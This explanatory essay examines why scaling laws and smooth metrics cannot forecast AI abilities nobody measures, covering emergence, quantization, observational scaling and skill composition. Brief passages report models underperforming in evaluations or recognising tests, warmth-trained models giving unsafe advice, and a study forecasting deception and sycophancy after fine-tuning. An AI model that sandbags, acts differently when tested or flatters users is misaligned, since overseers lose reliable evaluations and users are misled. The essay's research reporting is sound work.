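# Why smooth metrics cannot forecast AI abilities that nobody has thought to measure

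## Loss, benchmarks and the claim about unmeasured abilities

Large language models learn from large amounts of text and can then write, translate, calculate and program on request. Building a leading model is expensive, so developers want to know in advance what the next one will be able to do, and governments want to know what dangers it might bring. Both rely heavily on trend lines. Researchers test models of increasing size, fit a curve to the scores and extend it to predict how a bigger model will score. This works very well for some quantities, but it requires measurements from earlier models, and general-purpose models can do many things that nobody has chosen to measure.

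### How a model learns, and what loss records

A language model starts out as a mathematical function containing billions of random numbers, called parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the developers' software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next (a token is a word, a piece of a word or, often, a digit). The software then checks which token came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers, and they may connect it to tools such as a web browser. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that developers do not program a model's abilities explicitly, and that they test for them only after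 training.

Loss is the measure of error that drives the adjustments. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

loss = −ln p(correct token)

If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. The average loss over a large body of unseen text measures how well the model predicts, and lower is better.

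A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts this average from the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computing power. In its simplest form the loss L follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α a negative one. If α were −0.1, every doubling of N would cut the loss by about 7%. On logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line, and real models fall close to it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. It notes that the three inputs have to grow together, since a shortage of any one limits the gain. A developer can therefore estimate roughly how much a given amount of computing power will improve the loss before paying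 for the training run.

Lower loss also tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, but only on average. Any single task is a tiny fraction of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change a great deal while the overall loss barely moves. Suppose that three-digit sums supplied one token in every million of the test text. If a model's loss on those tokens went from 3 to zero, it would have mastered three-digit addition, but its average loss would have fallen by only 0.000003, too little to notice on a loss curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a particular day.

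### How the metric shapes the curve

Somebody has to test addition, then, to find out how well a model can add. A benchmark, which researchers use to compare models, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, called a metric. For a benchmark of addition problems with five-digit answers, one possible metric gives a point only if all five digits are right, while another gives partial credit by counting the wrong digits. The two metrics produce curves of very different shapes from the same answers.

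Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^5, and it gets 5 × (1 − p) digits wrong on average.

| Accuracy per digit | Loss per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 17% |
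| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% |

Accuracy per digit rises by the same amount from each row to the next, and each step removes an average of half a wrong digit per answer. The last column rises from about 3% to 59%, gaining 5 points in the first step and 26 in the last. The curve bends more sharply when answers are longer. With ten digits, the same improvement takes accuracy on the whole answer from 0.1% to 35%. A small test can also hide early progress. At an accuracy of 0.3 per digit, the model solves about one five-digit problem in 400, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 problems, and some larger model will then appear to have learned addition suddenly.

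Ganguli and colleagues report that versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered less than 1% of three-digit addition problems correctly, while a version with 13 billion answered 8% correctly and the version with 175 billion answered 80% correctly. If one treats each answer as three independent digits, the cube roots of the last two figures give accuracies per digit of roughly 43% and 93%. That is a large improvement, but it came with a thirteenfold increase in size and looks much less abrupt than the rise from 8% to 80%.

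Researchers often call an ability "emergent" when it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) tested whether the metric could account for such jumps. They had models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on plain accuracy.

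The pattern extended beyond arithmetic. In BIG-bench, a large benchmark, Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no partial credit. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which takes into account the probability the model gave the right option. They also deliberately produced jumps in small image-reconstruction networks, whose error fell smoothly with size. The networks seemed to gain an ability abruptly when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

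Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that tokens are independent is false, although the curves it yields resemble the published ones. They claim that some reported emergent abilities came from the analysis, and they state that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. CSET observes that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all, so the all-or-nothing score may matter more in practice than a smoother one, which is useful for helping to predict it.

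### What rescoring cannot reach

Each of these results starts from a task that somebody had already defined. Schaeffer and colleagues could redraw the curve for four-digit addition because they had addition problems, correct answers and a set of outputs to rescore. CSET notes that researchers developed the smooth metrics only after they had discovered the jumps. Suppose a developer tracks arithmetic, translation and law exams with smooth metrics, and its model also becomes able to work out where a photograph was taken. Rescoring the model's answers on the three tracked tasks would not reveal that ability, because a new metric only changes the scores of outputs the developer has already collected, and it has collected none for photographs.

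CSET writes that "we can't predict capabilities that we didn't think to measure in the first place." The sentence comes at the end of a list of remaining difficulties, without further argument, and reads almost like a truism. Its importance depends on whether models have significant abilities that benchmarks don't test. If benchmark designers had already covered nearly everything, the claim would still be true but would hardly matter.

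Ganguli and colleagues argue that large generative models combine a predictable loss with specific abilities, inputs and outputs that nobody can predict. In a footnote they add that the tasks researchers typically measure are not the only important ones, and that "the presence of unmeasured tasks is part of our thesis." They base the thesis on four features of these models.

Smooth general scaling means that loss falls predictably with scale, as scaling laws describe, and that average performance tends to rise as loss falls. Abrupt specific scaling means that performance on individual tasks can jump suddenly. Besides addition, Ganguli and colleagues cite a multiple-choice test of language understanding on which guessing scores 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring addresses this abruptness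 on individual tasks.

The other two features are open-ended inputs and open-ended outputs. A model accepts text on any subject, so an entire area of competence can stay unknown until somebody types an input that reveals it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found inputs that got it to discuss anything they liked. Ganguli and colleagues tried language models as recommendation systems and as predictors of criminal reoffending, two jobs for which developers did not normally deploy them. Even when the model, topic and task stay fixed, people find it hard to predict or control what the model will write.

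For abilities nobody has named, the openness of a model's inputs matters far more than how abruptly the abilities appear. An ability could improve smoothly through several generations of models and still surprise everyone because nobody had looked for it. Ganguli and colleagues say that creators and users may be unaware of most of what a trained model can do. They support this with examples and reasoning about open-endedness but give no count, so "most" is best read as a conjecture.

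People who argue about whether AI progress is predictable often run three questions together:

- How well will a particular future model do on a named task?
- When will models reach a given level on that task?
- Which tasks ought to have names, and tests, in the first place?

Scaling laws and smooth metrics can help forecast how well a model will do something and, if one also knows how fast companies will scale up their training, when it will be able to do it. Even these forecasts can be hard to make. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers with and without access to a language model spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks. The model did not seem to help. Forecasting the size at which a future model would help would require a smooth, easily measured proxy for that kind of planning, and CSET thinks developing one would not be straightforward.

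Still, RAND's researchers could design a trial because they already knew they were worried about biological weapons. The argument about unmeasured abilities concerns only the earlier choice of which tasks to test, and a perfect forecast for every existing benchmark would not settle that choice. Loss correlates with performance on many tasks, so when it falls, abilities that nobody has named are probably improving too. But this is too general to give an evaluator a reason to check photographs rather than poisons.

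The coverage gap consists of the abilities a model has that no test is tracking. Evaluators know about some of these abilities but have not measured them. The rest are unknown unknowns, abilities or behaviours that evaluators have not thought of.

### The "evaluation gap" in official assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term, "evaluation gap", for the broader problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the report, which appeared in February 2026. Much of the evaluation gap concerns tasks that already have names and benchmarks. Test questions may have appeared in the training data, multiple-choice formats permit shortcuts, and models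 sometimes perform worse in evaluations than elsewhere.

One study that Bengio and colleagues describe is a closer example of the coverage gap. Researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so the problem did not show up in the standard scores, although someone who knew to look for it could measure it fairly easily.

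Bengio and colleagues write that testing before release cannot anticipate all future failures because the possible uses and risks are so diverse. No widely accepted taxonomy of AI capabilities exists, so policymakers have to piece together what AI can do from a patchwork of benchmarks and other sources. Specific abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. Bengio and colleagues add that it remains hard to predict whether safeguards will protect against "unknown unknowns" that nobody is yet considering.

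The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since reached a similar view. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report*, launched on 1 July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel called evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic", as The Indian Express reported in *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Kumari's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* lists difficulties including models that memorise benchmark questions, models that may recognise when someone is testing them, and developers largely designing the safety evaluations of their own systems. These are mostly faults in existing tests. The two assessments are also not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chaired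 the panel behind the second.

Government institutes are trying to improve the tests. In July 2026 an international network that includes Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation, which Britain's AI Security Institute announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October the institute published its own technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

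## How far smooth trends can be extrapolated

The average loss is a weighted sum. If one sorts a body of test text into kinds, such as recipes, court rulings and chess notation, then

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

Here w₁ is the share of all tokens that are of the first kind, L₁ is the model's average loss on those tokens, and the shares add up to 1. When the loss on one kind of text falls, the overall average falls by that drop times the kind's share. Three-digit addition made up only one token in a million, so its term in such a sum was very small.

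Some abilities will be rarer still. Suppose an ability matters for one token in ten million, and a larger model's loss on those tokens is 4 lower than a smaller model's. The larger model then gives the right token about 55 times the probability that the smaller one did. The average loss over all tokens falls by 0.0000001 × 4, or 0.0000004.

Nobody could see such a change on a loss curve. A test set of ten million tokens would contain about one token that depends on the ability. If losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 2, the average over ten million of them has a sampling error of about 0.0006, which is about 1,600 times the size of the effect. Scoring both models on the same text removes much of that error, because the same passages tend to be hard for both. But even if the difference between the two models' losses had a standard deviation of only 0.5 per token, the test would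 need more than a trillion tokens to reduce the error to the size of the effect.

Even a perfectly precise measurement of the average would not show which kind of text the model had improved on. The average would also fall by 0.0000004 if the model improved by a trivial 0.0004 on a kind of text that supplies one token in a thousand. The developer cannot work out thousands of separate terms from their sum. The weights also depend only on how common each kind of text is, so an ability that is rare in the text but very useful or dangerous barely affects the average.

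### How separate skills can add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose an explanation for how loss can fall smoothly while models acquire abilities suddenly. They assume that a model learns in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a model has either learned it or not. They also assume that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequency with which text calls for each one follows a power law. If p(k) is the share of tokens that depend on the kth most common skill, then

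p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. With α at 0.4, text calls for the 100th skill about 630 times less often than for the first.

Suppose that the loss on tokens that need a given skill is b before the model learns it and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills then has a loss of a, plus an extra b − a on every token that needs a skill it lacks:

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

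The sum in brackets is the tail of a power law, which is itself very nearly a power law:

L(n) ≈ a + constant × n^−α

Each new skill causes a sudden drop in loss, but only on a small and shrinking share of tokens, so the average looks smooth. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows a power law in size with exponent α. If a model must see a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the loss also follows a power law in the amount of data, with the smaller exponent α/(α+1).

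Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles. To solve each puzzle, a network had to tell whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles were far more common than others, following a power law. When the researchers trained small networks of different sizes, the average loss fell with size along a smooth power law, but each puzzle had a rough size below which networks failed at it and above which they solved it. Bigger networks solved more puzzles, roughly from most to least common.

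The results were less clear for real language. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on each of about ten million tokens for Pythia, a family of openly available language models. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills at once. They admit that an entirely smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

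Other researchers have since modified or extended the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps. The paper offers alternatives that also produce power laws but make different assumptions about when models acquire skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization argument to derive a joint law for model size and data, arguing that both limit the number of skills a model can learn.

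If the quantization model were exactly right, a developer could work out α from the loss curve and estimate how quickly the remaining skills become rarer, but could not identify those skills, because the formula contains only their frequencies. The curve would be identical if the next skill were picking locks rather than diagnosing plant diseases, as long as the frequency was the same. Experiments comparing pairs of models have likewise found that the difference in loss does not track the number of differences in behaviour.

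Michaud and colleagues think their theory could be used to forecast when models will learn a skill, if one could estimate how often that skill would help to predict the training text. This would be valuable for an ability that someone is already worried about, but a forecaster has to identify a skill before estimating its frequency.

Researchers can recover more by keeping the losses on individual tokens instead of averaging them. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped tokens together if further training on them would adjust the model's parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups reflected a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence, and nobody had to list the skills beforehand. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites more recent work in which splitting the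 loss by groups of examples revealed breakthroughs that the average had obscured. But researchers can only group the predictions of a model that has already been trained, so the method helps them explore what that model has learned and does not forecast what the next one will learn. Michaud and colleagues also found that it required too much computation to apply to anything but the smallest model.

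### Predicting a task once somebody has named it

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which gives forecasters a stronger argument than the loss curve does. If a few general factors drive most scores, an ability that nobody has thought of is probably correlated with the abilities people already track, and a forecaster should be able to predict it once somebody names it.

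Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used 77 existing models from 21 families rather than training their own, and collected the models' scores on standard benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual understanding.

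They then applied principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and behaved like a general ability score. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, but the families differed in how efficiently they turned computing power into ability.

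To predict a new task, Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the three components:

accuracy ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three components. The weights β and the constant c come from the scores of weaker models on the new task. The sigmoid is nearly flat close to 0 and 1 and steep in between, so a steady rise in the components can produce what looks like a sudden jump in accuracy.

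The researchers usually fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that earlier work had labelled emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, the curve predicted the stronger models' accuracy much better than computing power alone did. The researchers also predicted how well models would work as agents, taking a series of actions to complete a task. They held out the top tenth of models on two agent benchmarks, which included GPT-4 on both, and fitted the curve to models that scored more than 10 percentage points lower. The prediction for GPT-4 was accurate, and it depended heavily on programming ability. In May 2024 the researchers published their fitted curves so that they could be tested on future models. By September they had checked them against 20 new models, including the largest version of Llama 3.1, and the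 curves for the emergent tasks still predicted accuracy well.

This is strong evidence that abilities are connected. Ruan and colleagues also cite a study in which one factor explained 85% of the variation on two leaderboards, and another in which three factors explained 82% of the variation on HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the largest factor in the HELM analysis, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

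However, the 97% is a share of the variation among benchmarks that people had already chosen. If a model's skill at locating photographs depends on something those benchmarks do not test, no component will reflect it. The method also needs results from weaker models on the new task, so somebody must first write a test and run it on those models.

A newer approach does not need earlier results on the new task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands on whoever answers it, from 0 to 5 or more. Most of the rubrics cover areas of knowledge or general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds. Two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the question is. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks,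 and its ratings agreed closely with those of a panel of five people.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict success or failure from the question's ratings and a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two other classifiers. One used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), and the other was a Llama model trained on the text of the questions. Their main measure was the AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

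| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | Tasks left out of training | Whole benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the general scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings gave the best predictions for unfamiliar material, but they too became less accurate as the material became less familiar. The drop was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 when the researchers left out whole benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a lack of varied and very difficult questions. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the project, reports about 88% accuracy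 on new tasks for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Those two models got about 70% of all the questions right, so always predicting success would have been about 70% accurate.

The scales also address a weakness of the factor studies. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) object that factors extracted from benchmark scores depend heavily on the models and benchmarks analyzed, and so go out of date quickly. The 18 scales are defined in advance and keep the same meaning when new models arrive, but people still have to choose them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics do not fully cover some dimensions, such as navigation, and leave out images and robotics.

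Several papers from 2026 attempt similar predictions using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that the technique often greatly improved predictions for large numbers of tasks left out of the fitting, and that selecting questions carefully cut the cost of estimating a model's abilities by a factor of about ten. *Beyond Scores* (2026) divided mathematics into fine-grained abilities, estimated them on one benchmark and predicted answers on another, beating simpler methods on all six benchmark pairs it tried. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) extends the approach to questions from a different scenario, which it describes as a harder problem. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026)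 takes questions that the three strongest reference models all get right and tests whether the way a model solves them predicts how well it would do on harder ones.

If this work keeps improving, checking an idea will take less effort. An evaluator who wondered whether a model could diagnose plant diseases would need only a few sample questions and their ratings to get a rough answer, and could check thousands of such ideas in a day. That would shrink the part of the coverage gap that evaluators know about but have not had time to measure. It would not help with unknown unknowns, because nobody would have written sample questions for them.

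### Where forecasts of named tasks go wrong

Even performance on an existing benchmark can be hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation of multiple-choice scores step by step, for five model families and twelve benchmarks, to find where predictability disappears between the loss and the score.

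Scoring starts with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. On one science benchmark, the correlation between this quantity and computing power was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The scoring software then discards everything except the answers on offer and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, after which the correlation was that high for only 40% of the questions. Finally, the software awards a point if the right answer has the highest probability, which weakens the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

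To forecast a model's score on multiple-choice questions, one has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and these can rise or fall as models grow. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the only other option 0.01, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 0.04 and the other option 0.05. Its loss on the right answer has improved, as the scaling law predicted, but it now gets the question wrong.

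The Brier score, a smoother metric that had removed some apparent jumps in Schaeffer's earlier work, did little to restore the correlation with computing power, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. These results concern single questions. Averages over many questions or benchmarks are steadier, which helps explain why Ruan and colleagues could predict overall scores well.

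Human forecasters have also had trouble predicting progress on named tasks. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores any model would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 (*AI forecasting two years in*). The best known were MATH, which consists of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. After one year the results were in the far right tail of the forecasts, and Steinhardt says that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. The best MATH score was 50.3%, which one forecaster, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, thought would very likely have been above their 95th percentile in any case.

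Another commenter recalled that when the forecasters made their predictions, the only MATH results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 without chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Extrapolating those results would have missed any gain from techniques that researchers had not yet applied to the benchmark.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports similar errors in a larger tournament. Specialists had assigned probabilities of 21.4% and 25% to the results that occurred on MATH and MMLU. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had assigned them 9.3% and 7.2%.

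Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions with outcomes on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. It's worrying that the largest miss was in a field where AI abilities can be dangerous, though one benchmark doesn't establish a pattern.

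### What a smooth index leaves open

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. In September 2026, Epoch AI's website reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Extending the trend 13 months from that score gives about 165. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167.

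So overall progress between the two models was close to the trend, and the index would have prepared planners well for the new model's general level. A rise of 17 points is also a good reason to look for new abilities, since models that improve on many tests at once have probably improved at other things. But the index reflects only the benchmarks in it. GPT-6 Astra would still have scored 167 if it had gained ten abilities that those benchmarks don't test, or none, so a score near the trend line is no evidence that the model brought few surprises.

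Forecasts of harmful behaviour face the same limit. Training a model on data with a narrow flaw, such as bad advice on one subject, can make it misbehave much more widely, and developers usually find out only afterwards. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such failures before training, using the data, the model and the kind of failure in question. They assembled more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 named failure modes, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

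Leading language models did badly when Chen and colleagues asked them directly for a forecast, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built system reached 0.80. It uses one AI model to inspect the data for harmful patterns and another to rate how strongly those patterns push towards each failure. A statistical formula then combines the ratings with how often the failure usually occurs and how prone the model already is to it. The researchers tested the system on models and datasets that were new to it, but only on failures from the prepared list. They measured the failures with multiple-choice questions, which they describe as a proxy for what models do in open conversation.

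One of Chen and colleagues' measurements might help predict failures that aren't on their list. For each dataset, they took the highest rating across all the failure modes as a sign of how strongly the data encourages misbehaviour in general. This number had a correlation of 0.79 with how many of the failures appeared after training. They suggest using it to predict whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, without specifying the kind. They propose testing this in future work by hiding some failure modes while building the forecaster and checking whether it can still flag them.

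## Whether a complete list of AI abilities could be written

Forecasts of named abilities would be enough if somebody could name every ability. Evaluators could then write a test for each one, run it on every new model and fit a curve to the results, which would be a long but finite job. There are several reasons to doubt that anyone could write such a list, and the best developed is that skills combine.

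### Combinations of skills

Understanding even a short text can take several skills. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader has to resolve the pronoun "they", which requires understanding "because" and knowing something about councils and demonstrations. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses this example, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, to introduce a mathematical account of how models acquire combinations of skills.

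Arora and Goyal picture language as a huge collection of short texts, each of which requires k skills drawn at random from a large set. A model understands a text if it can answer multiple-choice questions about it, such as "Who feared violence?" Its competence at a skill is the share of texts requiring that skill on which it answers correctly. They also divide the model's loss into an unavoidable part, which exists because a human writer could have continued the text in many ways, and an excess part, which they assume closely tracks the model's wrong answers. Under the scaling law they use, a tenfold increase in both model size and data roughly halves the excess.

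If a small model fails on 10% of texts and a larger one on 5%, and the texts are joined in random pairs, the larger model gets at least one text wrong in at most 10% of the pairs. That matches the small model's failure rate on single texts. Each text requires k skills, so a pair requires 2k, which can be treated as k composite skills made of two basic skills each. The same calculation as before then guarantees the larger model as much competence at pairs of skills as it guaranteed the small model at single skills. Another tenfold increase in scale extends this to sets of four, and another to sets of eight. The argument depends on random mixing, which ensures that whichever texts the model gets wrong involve so many different skills that few skills can have much more than their share of the errors.

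Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 basic skills. If a model becomes good at single skills after training on ten billion tokens, a larger one trained on ten trillion should be proficient at most sets of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such sets, or 250 trillion for every token of training text, so the model cannot have seen most of them.

Arora and Goyal's theory works without a list of the basic skills. They note that scholars have named thousands, and claim without evidence that models have "undoubtedly discovered many more that remain unnamed". Their guarantees apply only to text like the training data, and they accept that a model may fail to learn many skills and combinations of skills, which the theory cannot identify.

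Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the idea into a test. With a list of N skills, the number of possible sets of k is

N! / (k! × (N − k)!)

A list of 1,000 skills contains about 500,000 pairs, 41 billion sets of four and 8 trillion sets of five. A training text of ten trillion tokens would have just over one token for each set of five, and an evaluator who tested one set every second would need about 260,000 years. The numbers are larger for tasks done in steps. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) counts every possible sequence of simple tasks, which for five steps and 1,000 tasks gives 1,000^5, or a quadrillion.

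The test used 101 skills from logic, rhetoric and similar fields, and 100 fairly uncommon topics. Yu and colleagues picked skills and a topic at random and asked a model for a short passage illustrating all the skills. For example, they asked for two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and a *modus ponens* (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). Each model had three attempts at each combination, and the best one counted. GPT-4 graded the passages, and the researchers spot-checked the grades. A harder version left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if its name appeared in the passage. This table shows how often two models got full marks.

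| Number of skills | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 8% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 4% | 36% | 12% |
| 6 | – | 29% | 8% |

To find out whether GPT-4 was merely repeating combinations from its training text, Yu and colleagues estimated how many a large body of text could contain. In RedPajama, a public dataset, they put the frequency of an average skill at no more than 0.0144 per sentence, the frequency of an average topic at no more than 0.0022, and the number of sentences at no more than 50 billion. For five skills,

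0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

So the dataset would contain at most 7% of the possible combinations of five skills and a topic. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% in the harder version, so more than a third of its successes must have been on combinations that were not in the dataset. For six skills, the dataset would contain at most 0.1% of the combinations, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%. This is good evidence that models can combine skills in unfamiliar ways, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and the calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. The grades are also uncertain. Five language researchers marked some of the answers, and their marks differed from each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

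Few people would want a list of AI abilities to have a separate entry for using a metaphor and a red herring in a text about sewing. A combination seems to deserve its own entry if performance on the parts does not predict performance on the whole, or if the whole has consequences that the parts lack. Skill-Mix gives some evidence that performance on the parts is not enough. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to combine two skills, it earned 96% of the points available for skills. If its chance of success with each skill had stayed at 96% when they asked for six, it would have managed all six 78% of the time, but it did so 29% of the time. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) found shortfalls even on simple tasks that need one visual skill followed by one textual skill.

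However, an evaluator could account for much of this by also measuring how many skills a model can handle at once. Yu and colleagues say that a few hundred random combinations are enough to estimate average performance reliably, without testing all 8 trillion. But a random sample can miss rare, dangerous combinations. Finding personal details about a stranger and writing a friendly message are both ordinary skills, but together they make a convincing fraud possible. If 100 of the 8 trillion combinations were dangerous in a similar way, a random sample of 300 would have about one chance in 275 million of including any of them.

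### Uses that depend on goals and surroundings

A screwdriver is for turning screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on the user's goals and on what else is to hand. They say that the number of uses is indefinite, though not necessarily infinite, and that one cannot deduce one use from another. An engine block makes a good paperweight because it is heavy, but one cannot deduce from this that its corners can crack coconuts or that its cylinders can hold wine bottles.

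This applies well to AI models, particularly those with tools. Users supply the goals, and the tools determine what the model can affect. A model that can run programs on a computer can use any program installed there, so a program published next year could give an unchanged model new uses. A complete list written at the model's release would have to anticipate future software and equipment, and everything users might want.

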